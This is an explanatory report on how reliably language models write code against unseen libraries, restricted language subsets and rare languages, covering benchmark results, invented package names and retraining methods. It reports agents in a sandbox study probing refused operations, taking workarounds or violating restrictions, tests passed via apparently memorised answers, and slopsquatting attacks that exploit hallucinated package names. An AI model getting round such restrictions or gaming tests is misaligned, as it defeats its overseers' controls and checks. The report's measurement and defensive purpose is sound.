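# How reliably language models write code against unfamiliar or restricted APIs and language subsets

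## What counts as unfamiliar or restricted code, and how is reliability measured?

Large language models learn from very large collections of text to predict what comes next, and programmers have used them to write software since about 2021. The programmer describes a function in ordinary language and the model returns source code. Most published tests use Python or Java and well-known libraries, which have many public examples. But much real programming involves internal company libraries that no outsider has seen, new languages with only a few hundred public projects, or platforms that forbid operations that are common elsewhere.

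Performance can collapse in languages with very little public code. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and two models from the Qwen family, all of them old by now. The four models solved roughly 59 to 89 percent of a set of hard exercises in Python and Java, but about 1 percent at best of the same exercises in two such languages.

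### Where a model's code comes from

A model writes code one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a bracket or part of a word. The model uses the prompt and the code so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one, appends it, and repeats until it draws a special end marker. Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generative Compilation* that this procedure can produce any string and does not guarantee a valid program in the target language.

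The probabilities come from training. Codex, the model behind an early version of GitHub's Copilot assistant, was trained on Python files collected from 54 million public repositories (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*). Those files contain many calls to `df.dropna()`, which removes missing values in the data library pandas. When the task is to clean a table, the model therefore predicts `dropna` as a likely continuation after `df.`, without looking the name up.

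A name that never occurred in the training data can get into a model's output in only three ways. The prompt can supply it, in documentation or an example. The model can find it by experiment, if it is able to list a library's contents or to run a call and read the error. Otherwise the model has to guess, usually from how similar libraries name things. Guesses are sometimes right, but a wrong one often produces a hallucinated name, which is a package, function or parameter that looks plausible but does not exist. The same applies to a library's rules. *To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ndonnx, a Python array library that appeared in 2024. Its `multiply` function fails unless at least one input is already an ndonnx array, a requirement that can't be guessed from the function's name.

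### Three kinds of unfamiliarity

One kind of unfamiliar code uses a library the model has not seen. An API is the set of functions, types and calls that a library or service offers to programs. In this case, the model knows the programming language but not the library's API. *When Language Model Meets Private Library* (2022) created this case by renaming the keywords of two public libraries, pandas and NumPy. A follow-up, *Private-Library-Oriented Code Generation with Large Language Models* (2023), lists the replacements: pandas becomes monkey, `df` becomes `kf`, and `dropna` becomes `sipna`.

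```python
clean = df.dropna()   # pandas
clean = kf.sipna()    # the same operation in "monkey"
```

Both lines are ordinary Python, but programming skill isn't enough to work out that "remove the missing values" calls for `sipna`. Real private libraries probably have names that are easier to guess but are harder in every other way, because their designs and conventions are new too.

Renamed libraries can also become familiar to later models. When *EVOR* (2024) ran the renamed-library tests on a later model, CodeLlama, it scored 80.2 percent on the monkey tasks without any documentation. *EVOR* suggests that CodeLlama may have trained on the tests, which had been on GitHub since 2022. Researchers who call a library "unseen" therefore have to justify that for each model and date.

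A language the model has barely seen is a different problem, because now the grammar itself is in doubt. Researchers speak of low-resource languages, such as Lua or Racket, which have little public code, and of no-resource languages, which have almost none in the training data. The gaps are large. In July 2025 Giagnorio and colleagues counted 21.5 million public GitHub repositories for Python, 22,200 for Racket, 2,900 for Gleam and 400 for MoonBit, the last two being their no-resource cases. One of their MoonBit tasks asks for the volume of a cube:

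```
fn volume_cube(l: Int) -> Int {
  return l * l * l;
}
```

The prompt supplies the first line, and the second would also be valid Java or Rust, so a model can pass this task without knowing any MoonBit. Knowledge of other languages soon stops being enough. MoonBit's `Array` corresponds to a Python list, and its `FixedArray` to what Python calls an array. Constructs from a better-known language that the target compiler rejects are called foreign syntax. Giagnorio and colleagues report that the great majority of failures in Gleam and MoonBit were syntax errors. In better-known languages, such errors typically made up less than a tenth of failures, though the figure was about 30 percent for Java, whose syntax has many compulsory parts.

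Then there is the familiar language with features removed, or language subset. Starlark, the configuration language of the build tool Bazel, looks like Python, and according to Bazel's *Starlark Language* it does not allow recursion, meaning a function that calls itself. The following is correct Python and wrong Starlark:

```python
def total(items):
    if not items:
        return 0
    return items[0] + total(items[1:])
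```

A `for` loop inside the function does the same job legally. A `for` loop outside any function is again an error.

With Starlark, the model lacks only a list of what is prohibited. A later version of Bazel's documentation notes that Starlark rarely behaves differently from Python except where it raises an error. Nearly everything the model has learned about Python still applies, but in the few places where it doesn't, the training data strongly favors the wrong answer. An unseen library doesn't pose this problem because the model has no habit to follow.

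ArkTS, Huawei's language for HarmonyOS applications, takes most of its syntax from TypeScript but forbids several things TypeScript allows, including the type `any`, which lets a variable hold any value. The official *TypeScript to ArkTS Cookbook* explains that knowing every type in advance lets the compiler verify more of the program before it runs. *ArkEval* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls ArkTS a "false friend" of TypeScript, a term linguists use for words that look alike but mean different things. The CodeArts Model Team (2026), in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*, examined the compile failures of a large model, GLM-4.7, and found that most broke rules specific to ArkTS, above all the ban on `any`. Further training on fewer than a thousand worked examples cut the `any` errors significantly, as one would expect if they came from habit rather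 than inability. In *Porting Declarative UI to HarmonyOS* (2026), models converted app interfaces from Apple's SwiftUI framework, and object literals without a declared type, which ArkTS prohibits, made up 22.7 percent of all errors in the direct conversions.

ArkTS restricts TypeScript but also adds interface rules, such as special markers for values that should refresh the screen when they change. Its failure rates therefore combine errors from habitually using forbidden features with errors from not knowing the added rules. Capability-safe Scala is one example of a language closer to a pure subset. Its designers remove features so that the compiler can check what a program is able to access.

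### Stated and enforced restrictions

A language subset is one example of a restriction, and restrictions differ in how they reach the model. A stated restriction is one that somebody puts into words for the model: "do not use the network". An enforced restriction is one that a compiler or an operating system imposes, whether or not anyone has mentioned it. Either can occur without the other. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, describe an earlier test, τ-bench, whose prompt sets out the rules of a business while the software enforces only basic validity checks. Their own Boundary-Bench does the reverse. It runs agents on command-line tasks while the operating system limits network access, file writing and administrator rights, and nobody informs the agent. (An agent is a language model that works in a loop, running commands and reading the results before it answers.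 The software around it, which supplies the tools, files and command line, is the harness.)

It also matters when the code is checked. A compiler checks the whole program before any of it runs. If it finds an error, the message can go straight back to the model for another try, in a cycle called a repair loop, and a failed round loses little more than time. A restriction on a running program is applied one operation at a time. The system can refuse a download or a file write (a denial) in the middle of a task, perhaps after earlier steps have already changed things.

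Compiler errors also tend to identify the broken rule more clearly than system errors do. An ArkTS programmer who writes the wrong kind of object literal gets a diagnostic labeled `arkts-no-untyped-obj-literals`, which almost fully explains the problem. An agent in Boundary-Bench gets an ordinary system error: HTTP 403 for a blocked website, EROFS for a write to a read-only disk, or EPERM for an operation that needs more privilege. Those codes also have many innocent causes. A 403 may mean that a login has expired, that a site rejects automated visitors, or that a company's security team has blocked the site. EPERM may mean that the agent forgot to request rights it could have had, or that its owner never meant it to have them. It is sensible to try another approach if the cause is a bug, but it may be better to stop and ask if the cause is a rule. The code alone doesn't show which it is,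 so a model that treats a rule as a bug has not necessarily chosen to ignore the rule.

### Four responses to a block

A blocked model can fail or stop. The log then shows either a final message that the task is impossible or a wrong or missing result when the session ends.

An agent can probe, which here means repeating an operation that the system has already refused or trying close variants of it. Probing appears in the log as a run of similar denials. A single denial doesn't count as probing, because an agent that doesn't know about a rule has to run into it once.

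A model can respond to a denial with a permitted workaround, which is another route to the goal that stays inside the restriction. The log then shows a denial followed by a different operation that succeeds. One Boundary-Bench task needs a statistics package for the language R. In 31 of 36 trials under the strictest policy, requests to the main mirrors of CRAN, R's public archive, returned a 403 error. The agents then tried further mirrors until they found that a permitted operating-system repository carried the package. These logs show probing followed by a permitted workaround, but the two are hard to distinguish because a person would also try a second mirror if the first server were broken. Repeated requests do not always reflect a decision by the model either, since package installers retry their host by default. Davidovich and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish deliberate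 retries from automatic ones in their records.

Finally, it can commit a violation, an action that breaks the restriction or defeats its purpose. Violations are the hardest of the four to find, because an action that gets past a restriction usually produces no error, and only a reader who knows the rule will notice it in the log. When the CodeArts Model Team tested agents on old software bugs, it prohibited `git log` and `git show` because they could reveal the later, official fix. Some agents' settings did not allow the commands to be fully disabled, so the team searched those agents' logs afterwards and marked any otherwise successful run as a failure if either command appeared. An action counts as a violation regardless of what the agent knew or intended, even if nobody stated the rule.

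### Counting successes

The usual score for generated code is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves in a single attempt. A task counts as solved only if the program passes every test, so a program that passes three tests out of four scores zero. Compile rate is the share of programs that the compiler accepts, whether or not they do the right thing. As *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) points out, a program that does not compile is never functionally correct, so pass@1 cannot exceed the compile rate in any compiled language.

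Compile rate is a poor substitute for pass@1 because it can rank models in the wrong order. Xie and colleagues had eight models repair 502 real ArkTS problems, with no chance to compile or test before submitting. GLM-5.2 had the highest compile rate, 54.38 percent, but only 8.37 percent of its repairs worked. Only 34.26 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's repairs compiled, but 19.32 percent worked. About 15 percent of GLM's compiling repairs worked, compared with about 56 percent of GPT's.

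Many studies also report pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. The obvious way to measure it is to generate *k* programs per task and see whether any passes, but that gives noisy results. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number *n*, count the *c* programs that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The denominator counts every possible handful of *k* programs from the *n*. The numerator counts the handfuls that contain only failures. Suppose a model writes 10 programs and 3 pass. For k = 1 the formula gives 1 − 7/10, or 0.30. For k = 5 there are 252 possible handfuls, of which 21 contain no working program, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, about 0.92. The score for a whole benchmark is the average over its tasks. It is tempting to take the success rate of 0.30 and compute 1 −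 0.7⁵ instead, but that comes to 0.83, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased.

A pass@5 of 0.92 indicates near-reliability only for someone who can tell which of the five programs works. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that knows the tests choose the best sample. Their figures, though old, show how much the oracle contributes. A refined version of Codex solved 37.7 percent of 164 Python problems with one sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 77.5 percent when the tests were used to choose among them, and 44.5 percent when the choice was the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability. A programmer with an unfamiliar library and no tests is much closer to the last case. A compiler helps a little by ruling out samples that do not compile.

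Two pass@1 scores may not measure the same thing, because what counts as an attempt varies. In one-shot generation, an attempt is one program, which the model writes without running it or seeing an error. For an agent, an attempt is a whole session, which may include dozens of commands and several rounds of repair. Rounds of repair differ from the *k* samples in pass@k, which are independent, so the model doesn't see the errors from one sample when it writes the next.

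All of these scores depend on how well the tests check the work. Some of the ndonnx and numba-cuda tasks that Zhang and colleagues set can be solved without calling the library, so a pass does not prove that the model can use it. In restricted environments, tests can also fail correct work or pass answers that the agent may not have worked out. In one Boundary-Bench task, agents had to build the database SQLite. The original test checked only the location where an administrator would install the program, and none of the 36 trials under the strictest policy passed. After Davidovich and colleagues changed the test to check the agent's workspace as well, 80.6 percent passed. In another task, agents had to count the tokens in a dataset that the policy blocked. Thirteen trials still passed because the agent submitted the exact expected number. The researchers suspect that the models had memorised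 the answer, but this cannot be confirmed from the logs.

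## How often do models invent packages and API calls?

Package names are the easiest of a model's inventions to count. A package is a bundle of code that programmers can install with one command, and most public Python and JavaScript packages are listed in two online registries, PyPI and npm respectively. A name missing from the relevant registry is probably hallucinated. Invented functions and parameters are harder to count because each library has its own list of valid ones, which changes from version to version.

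### Invented packages

The usual baseline is *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), in which 16 models wrote 576,000 programs in Python and JavaScript. On average, 5.2 percent of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7 percent for open models, whose weights anyone can download. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59 percent.

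In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) repeated the experiment in April 2026 with five newer models and the same prompts. About 20,000 of the prompts are questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote another 20,000 or so. Half of all the prompts are for Python code and half are for JavaScript. Each model answered each prompt once, for a total of 199,840 answers. A script then collected the packages that the answers installed or imported.

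In November 2026 Churilov checked the doubtful names against the live registries, using two independent methods for each registry in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as absent only if all four checks agreed. If somebody created the package after the model wrote its name, the name still counted as invented.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Python mentions only | JavaScript mentions only | Generations with an invented name | Refused or no usable code |
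|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

All five models have rates between that of the best single model of 2024 and the average for commercial models that year. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model among them, no longer stands out from the rest. The best rate has hardly changed in two years, although models became much better at programming in that time.

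Every model did worse in Python than in JavaScript, the opposite of what Spracklen and colleagues found. Churilov suggests that Python's naming conventions are less regular, which allows more plausible wrong names, but did not test this.

The share of generations that contain an invented package is lower than the share of mentions that are invented, mainly because many answers name no package. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 1,098 invented mentions, which at a rate of 3.63 percent implies about 30,000 mentions across 39,969 generations, or fewer than one per generation. Refusals lower the rate per generation further, because an answer without code can't contain an invented package but still counts as a generation. This is why GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention and the lowest per generation. The rate per mention is the better guide to whether a given package name can be trusted, while the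 rate per generation measures how often a user with this mix of questions would encounter an invented package.

### Deciding what counts as invented

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave higher rates, from 4.62 to 6.10 percent of mentions. The corrected method lowered every model's figure by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the count of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098, and most of the drop came from 189 mentions in which the model had written correct code. Python packages often have one name for installing and another for importing:

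```
pip install pillow        # the package's name in the registry
from PIL import Image     # the same package inside a program
```

A script that looks for a package called `PIL` will wrongly report it as invented. Another 51 mentions were of packages that already existed when the model named them but were missing from the 2025 lists Churilov first used. A further 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a name, for example because they contained a space. The remaining dozen were names whose status Churilov could not settle, plus one spelling variant.

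Built-in modules can also be miscounted as inventions, because they need no installation and have no entry in the registry. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average invention rate of 24.7 percent for Python across eight models, some of them very small. Without a correction for built-in modules, the rate would have been 32.3 percent. (Churilov found no such modules among the doubtful names.) Even the corrected rate is about five times Churilov's. One Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters invented nearly half of the 100,896 packages it named. The best open models may now match commercial ones, but small models that run on a laptop still invent packages at 2024 rates.

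A registry check can also miss errors. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that a recent paper had listed as examples of invented packages and found all four on PyPI. One was `tabula`, which a model may recommend for extracting tables from PDF files. The PDF tool is called `tabula-py`, while `tabula` formats text tables and was last released in 2012. A registry check would count `tabula` as a success because it tests only whether a package exists, not whether the model chose the right one.

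Churilov's experiment has other limits. The prompts had been public since January 2025, so the models may have trained on them, which would make the rates too low. The rate also varied with the type of prompt. Across all models, it was 2.28 to 3.10 percent for the two sets of Stack Overflow questions and 4.79 to 5.44 percent for the two model-written sets. The models had no tools and could not search a registry. Neither Claude model used extended thinking, and GPT-5.4-mini ran at its minimal reasoning setting. The DeepSeek service may have switched to a newer model during the run. The script also ignored several common ways of listing packages, such as requirements files.

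Python and JavaScript also have the most public examples. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) notes that the early studies focused on such mainstream languages and left smaller ones largely unexamined. An invention rate of 4 or 5 percent is therefore probably lower than is typical for a model without tools.

### Names that every model invents

The five models invented 2,282 distinct package names, including 104 that all five invented. Those 104 names made up about 42 percent of all invented mentions (2,699 of 6,363). More than half of the 104 are one edit away from the name of a registered package. Churilov suggests that the models may have learned from the same tutorials, which often refer to a package by an informal name, or that they may extend a real naming convention too far. An example of the second is the npm names that begin with `@ember/`, which are real modules of the Ember framework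 but come inside its main package and can't be installed separately.

Anyone can register an unused name on PyPI or npm, fill the package with malicious code and wait for a model to recommend it, an attack known as slopsquatting. If all five models invent the same name, one malicious package can reach users of all four companies' models.

In an early demonstration described by Willison in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, the researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package as `huggingface-cli`, a name that models had invented. It drew 30,000 downloads in three months, though download counts include automated traffic. *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that researchers used invented names to run their own code through popular AI assistants.

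Such registrations seem to be rare so far. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of Churilov's 2,282 names (about 1 percent), and at least one of the 25 packages carried malware. The others may belong to attackers, defenders or people who wanted the name. Churilov's list of shared names had accidentally become public. The published names were not registered more often than the rest, but the samples were too small to detect anything but a large effect. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

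### Real packages, wrong imports

A program that names only real packages can still fail, because it must also import the right component from each package. Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, using LangChain, AutoGen and CrewAI, three Python frameworks for building applications on language models. The developers of all three often reorganize the code. The researchers derived 100 tasks from public projects, had models including Mistral and DeepSeek write the programs, and checked every import by hand against the official documentation.

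Of the 100 programs, 84 had at least one import error, and the total was 228. Only 28 of these errors, or 12.3 percent, were inventions, such as an `OpenAIGym` class that the OpenAI library has never contained. The largest group, 93 errors, consisted of real components that the model looked for in the wrong place:

```python
from langchain.chat_models import ChatOpenAI   # wrong location
from langchain_openai import ChatOpenAI        # right location
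```

In another 79 cases, the program used a component without importing it. Seventeen imports relied on an outdated interface, and 11 were never used, which is untidy but harmless.

The 84 percent is not comparable to Churilov's 4 or 5 percent, because Majdoub and colleagues counted programs rather than names and included errors where the model invented nothing. They also chose these frameworks because they change quickly, so models should do better with a stable library.

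Majdoub and colleagues then gave 300 similar tasks to five models, again without tools or documentation. GPT-5 made the fewest errors, 168, and Llama 3 the most, 339. GPT-5's most common error was an outdated import (49 cases), while invented imports accounted for 28. They rated 81 percent of GPT-5's programs as correct, but they only compiled the programs and checked their use of libraries, without running tests, so the pass@1 score would probably be lower.

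### Wrong endpoints and parameters

Web APIs are harder for a model than ordinary libraries. A program uses one by sending a request over the internet to a service such as Slack or Google Calendar. Each operation has its own address, or endpoint, and accepts its own set of arguments. The valid combinations are in the service's documentation, and nothing on the programmer's machine lists them. This request creates a new calendar:

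```javascript
axios.post('.../calendar/v3/calendars', {
  summary: 'Team holidays',
  timeZone: 'Europe/Berlin'
});
```

In Google's Calendar API, the field for a calendar's title is named `summary`. A model that has not memorized this would reasonably guess `name` or `title`, and the request would be wrong.

Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2025) built 395 code-completion tasks for *Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation*, one for each endpoint of four services: Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. The model received a one-line description of the operation and the opening of the JavaScript call, but no documentation. The researchers ran the finished code in a closed environment that intercepted the request before it left the machine. They compared the request's address, method and arguments with those of the correct request, and checked whether the service's specification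 allowed each part.

GPT-4o got 60 percent of the requests entirely right. The best of 21 open models, Code Llama with 70 billion parameters, got 30 percent. Among the open models whose code ran, between 14 and 39 percent of the addresses were not in the specification. For GPT-4o, 9 percent were not in the specification, and another 13 percent were real endpoints that did something else.

In a second version of the test, the starter code contained the correct endpoint, and the model only had to fill in the arguments. Scores rose to 77 percent for GPT-4o and 40 percent for Code Llama. Even then, 5 percent of the arguments GPT-4o wrote were illegal for that endpoint, as were 6 to 31 percent of those the open models wrote.

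These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones should do much better on services as well known as Slack. Some of the low scores also have nothing to do with API knowledge. The Qwen2.5-Coder models scored zero on the full task because they mostly refused to continue the starter code, yet one of them got 37 percent right when given the endpoint.

### Rarely used calls

How often a call appears in public code has a very large effect on whether models write it correctly. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) measured this in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, using 622 Python tasks, each requiring a particular call to Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. They counted how often each call occurs in The Stack v2, a very large public collection of code for training models. They judged an answer valid if its function name and arguments matched the documented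 signature, the list of parameters a function accepts.

| Model | Common calls (over 100 occurrences) | Medium (11 to 100) | Rare (10 or fewer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.66% | 78.67% | 38.58% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.24% | 70.00% | 34.83% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 88.78% | 57.33% | 24.72% |
| DeepSeekCoder-1.3B | 79.02% | 22.67% | 5.24% |

A very small model scored within 15 points of GPT-4o on common calls. On rare calls, GPT-4o was about seven times as good but still succeeded only 38.58 percent of the time. A test that uses only popular calls can therefore make models look more alike and more reliable than they are. GPT-4o's score of about 90 percent on a standard set of Python exercises at the time also didn't reveal its weakness on rare calls. In the first setup Jain and colleagues tried, documentation raised its success rate on those calls only to 47.94 percent.

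The pattern continues for APIs with fewer than ten occurrences. In *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (2025), small models invented 12.75 percent of calls to public libraries but 85.25 percent of calls to functions internal to a Huawei project.

### Calls that used to be right

Models can also make mistakes with a popular library if it changes. Their training data mixes code for many versions of the library, and there has been more time for people to write code for the older ones. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, three scientific libraries familiar to most models. It separated stable functions, which stayed the same in every version, from evolving ones, which were added, removed or altered between versions. The models had to fill in missing calls in real code, name a function from its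 description, and give signatures from memory.

GPT-5.5 scored 92.3 percent on stable functions and 86.1 percent on evolving ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3 and 82.4 percent, and the largest Qwen3.5 model scored 80.2 and 68.9 percent. The gap was widest for the newest library versions. Cipollone and colleagues ran these tests without tools or extended thinking, then repeated the PyTorch tests on three models with reasoning on. Scores rose, but the gap between stable and evolving functions still widened from release to release.

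Telling the model which version the project used did not help. Describing what the missing call should do, with the call's name removed, raised scores by 10 to 20 points. Much of that gain probably comes from making the task clearer, since the surrounding code alone often leaves several calls possible.

Cipollone and colleagues also sorted every wrong answer by looking it up in a table of all functions in all versions. Most often, the model had chosen a function that existed in the right version but was wrong for the task. It rarely named a function that belonged only to another version, because uncertain models defaulted to common functions that work in almost every version. But when models reproduced whole signatures, about 6 to 14 percent of the parameters belonged to another version, and 7 to 42 percent appeared in no recorded signature, although functions with flexible argument lists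 may accept some of these.

An agent would look up a call that fails, but it has no reason to look up a familiar function that runs. Much of what goes wrong with a well-known library involves such functions, so a count of invented packages and calls leaves it out.

*When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can use an API change described in the prompt. It covered 270 updates to popular Python libraries from after December 2023. The 11 models tested, which were older and mostly small, could not have learned these updates in training. Each prompt stated what had changed and asked for an example of the new usage. On average, 74.64 percent of the answers tried to use the new interface, and 42.55 percent of those ran. Multiplying the two averages suggests that roughly a third of all answers tried the new interface and ran. When the prompt also included the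 full documentation, 66.36 percent of the answers that tried the new interface ran.

Among answers that did not take up the change, the most common failure was leaving out the new function (42.1 percent), while 16.4 percent used the old one. Wrong parameters were a leading cause of crashes in answers that tried the new interface. An earlier study by Wang and colleagues, cited by Ashik and colleagues, found deprecated calls (ones that the library's makers advise against) at rates of 25 to 38 percent when models were not told about a change.

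### How small error rates add up

The five models in Churilov's test average about 4.5 percent invented mentions, which sounds tolerable. But a single missing package can stop a program from starting. Suppose that a program mentions ten packages and that each mention has a 4.5 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are right is 0.955 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.63. The chance of at least one invented package is therefore

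1 − 0.955¹⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37 percent.

Real errors are correlated, which changes the result. A program on an obscure subject is likely to need several obscure packages, while a program on a common subject may need none. One mistake can also cause many errors. For example, a model that follows LangChain's old layout will get several imports wrong at once. Jain and colleagues note that when a model invents a call, it tends to invent the handling of the call's result in the lines that follow.

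If errors cluster in this way, fewer programs contain errors at the same average rate, but each affected program contains more of them. In the extreme case, 4.5 percent of the programs would have all ten names wrong and the rest would have none wrong. With clustering, the share of programs with at least one wrong name is between 4.5 and 37 percent.

Majdoub and colleagues counted 228 import errors in 100 programs, and 84 of the programs had at least one. If the errors had fallen at random, about 90 programs would have had one, which suggests mild clustering. The comparison is rough because longer programs have more room for errors.

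Chains of calls are harder still, since each call depends on the results of earlier ones. In *Evaluating LLMs on Sequential API Call Through Automated Test Generation*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2025) tested models on 120 tasks that each require a sequence of five calls, with the documentation in the prompt. The best model, GPT-4.1, passed 56 percent. It passed 78 percent of the tasks that used PyTorch, which would correspond to about 95 percent reliability per call if errors were independent. On a little-known web service it passed less than half as many. In the tasks that used a speech service, most of the failing programs ran to the end but produced the wrong result, such as a phone call in the wrong voice.

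Models also repeat errors when given the same prompt again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced invented packages and ran each ten more times. According to IT Brew's *Why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025), 43 percent of the invented names appeared in all ten runs. An average rate of 4.5 percent can include prompts that the model gets wrong nearly every time, and asking again without new information will not help with those.

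## How does accuracy fall as a language gets rarer?

Accuracy depends on how common the language is, as well as how common the API call is. As languages get less popular, accuracy falls slowly and unevenly over a very wide range, then drops sharply to almost zero for languages that barely appear in the training data.

### The same tasks in nine languages

The clearest evidence comes from Giagnorio and colleagues, who tested models on the same tasks in two high-resource languages, five low-resource ones and two no-resource ones. For each task, the model received a description of a function and the function's first line, and wrote the rest in one go. Each model tried every task ten times in each language, and the researchers averaged the pass@1 scores.

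Identical tasks were hard to find. The 2023 project MultiPL-E had translated two sets of short Python exercises and their tests into many other languages, and Giagnorio and colleagues used both. A harder collection, McEval, covered 40 languages but had different problems for each, so a low score in one language might only mean that its problems were harder. The researchers pooled the hard problems from all 40 languages, dropped any that were duplicated, untested or tied to one language, and translated the remaining 227 into all nine languages. ChatGPT drafted the translations, but its tests for Gleam and MoonBit needed major repairs because it could not write those languages reliably either. A later check of 346 translated tasks found faults in 14 descriptions and two sets of tests, far too few to explain the differences below.

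These are the pass@1 scores on the 227 hard problems, in percent:

| Language | Public repositories | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 77.7 | 88.9 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 59.3 | 86.4 | 72.6 | 64.7 |
| R | 981,000 | 55.0 | 80.1 | 47.9 | 40.3 |
| Lua | 517,000 | 65.4 | 69.1 | 62.1 | 54.5 |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 53.8 | 84.0 | 31.6 | 27.0 |
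| Julia | 81,000 | 52.4 | 73.2 | 48.4 | 44.8 |
| Racket | 22,200 | 32.3 | 52.1 | 33.0 | 28.2 |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| MoonBit | 400 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Among the languages from Python down to Racket, popularity predicts scores poorly. Java has about 120 times as many repositories as Haskell, but o3-mini did almost as well in Haskell as in Java. Qwen 3's Haskell score was less than half its Java score. Across the three sets of tasks, models did better in Lua than in R in 11 of 12 comparisons, although Lua has about half as many repositories. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that Lua benefits from its similarity to Python.

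Accuracy falls far more steeply between Racket and Gleam than between Python and Racket. o3-mini lost 37 points between Python and Racket, where the number of repositories falls about a thousandfold, and another 52 points between Racket and Gleam, where it falls only eightfold. But the repository counts date from July 2025, after the models' training data ended (October 2023 for the two OpenAI models and March 2024 for Qwen 2.5 Coder). Before March 2024, GitHub had only 560 Gleam repositories and 7 MoonBit ones, so the gap in training data between Racket and Gleam was probably much wider than eight to one. *CangjieBench* (2026), a test for another young language, points out that Lua and R, by contrast, have long histories and still appear in modern training data. The study includes no language between Racket and Gleam, so it is unclear where the steep drop begins.

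### Training on the little code there is

Giagnorio and colleagues then tried to teach the models Gleam and MoonBit. The method that needed the fewest resources was to add material to the prompt, either the five most similar code examples or relevant passages from the official documentation. Both helped on easy tasks, and examples helped slightly more often. On the hard problems, five examples raised GPT-4o's score in Gleam only from 0.97 to 1.23 percent. The best result in MoonBit was 12 percent, from o3-mini with examples.

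The researchers also prepared a manual covering everything the test problems required, to estimate the most a prompt could achieve. A real user could not write such a manual without knowing the problems in advance. With the manual, Qwen 2.5 Coder still solved only 1.76 percent of the hard problems in Gleam and 6.61 percent in MoonBit.

Training worked better. Companies often release an open model in two versions: a base model, which only continues text, and an instruct model, which has had further training to follow requests. The researchers fine-tuned instruct models on pairs of descriptions and finished functions. Separately, they gave base models further pre-training, which continues a model's original training on whole files and documentation. Here are the results for Qwen 2.5 Coder on the hard problems:

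| Method | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct model, no help | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Instruct model with the special manual | 1.8% | 6.6% |
| Instruct model, fine-tuned | 3.0% | 10.9% |
| Base model, further pre-trained | 12.5% | 25.9% |
| Further pre-trained, with instruction-following added | 26.1% | 32.6% |

Further pre-training probably beat fine-tuning because it could use more of the available code. Fine-tuning needs functions with descriptions, which most lack, so it had only 3.6 million tokens for Gleam and 0.5 million for MoonBit, compared with 28.3 million and 13.7 million for pre-training. The researchers also pre-trained a smaller model, Qwen 3 with 8 billion parameters. Averaged over both models and both languages, pre-training brought pass@1 on the hard problems to a little over 15 percent.

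### Adding instruction-following by arithmetic

A pre-trained base model makes a poor assistant because it doesn't reliably follow requests. Teaching it to do so in the usual way takes large datasets that companies rarely publish. Giagnorio and colleagues instead took the ability from the existing instruct model. A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training, and the method only adds and subtracts them:

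1. Train the base model further on Gleam.
2. Subtract each weight of the original base model from the same weight in the official instruct model. The differences record what instruction training changed.
3. Add these differences to the weights of the Gleam-trained model.

In short:

new model = Gleam-trained model + (instruct model − base model)

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 in the instruct model and 0.46 after training on Gleam. Instruction training raised it by 0.03, so its value in the new model is 0.46 + 0.03, or 0.49. The models must have the same size and structure so that each weight has a counterpart in the others. The arithmetic runs on ordinary processors and takes very little computation.

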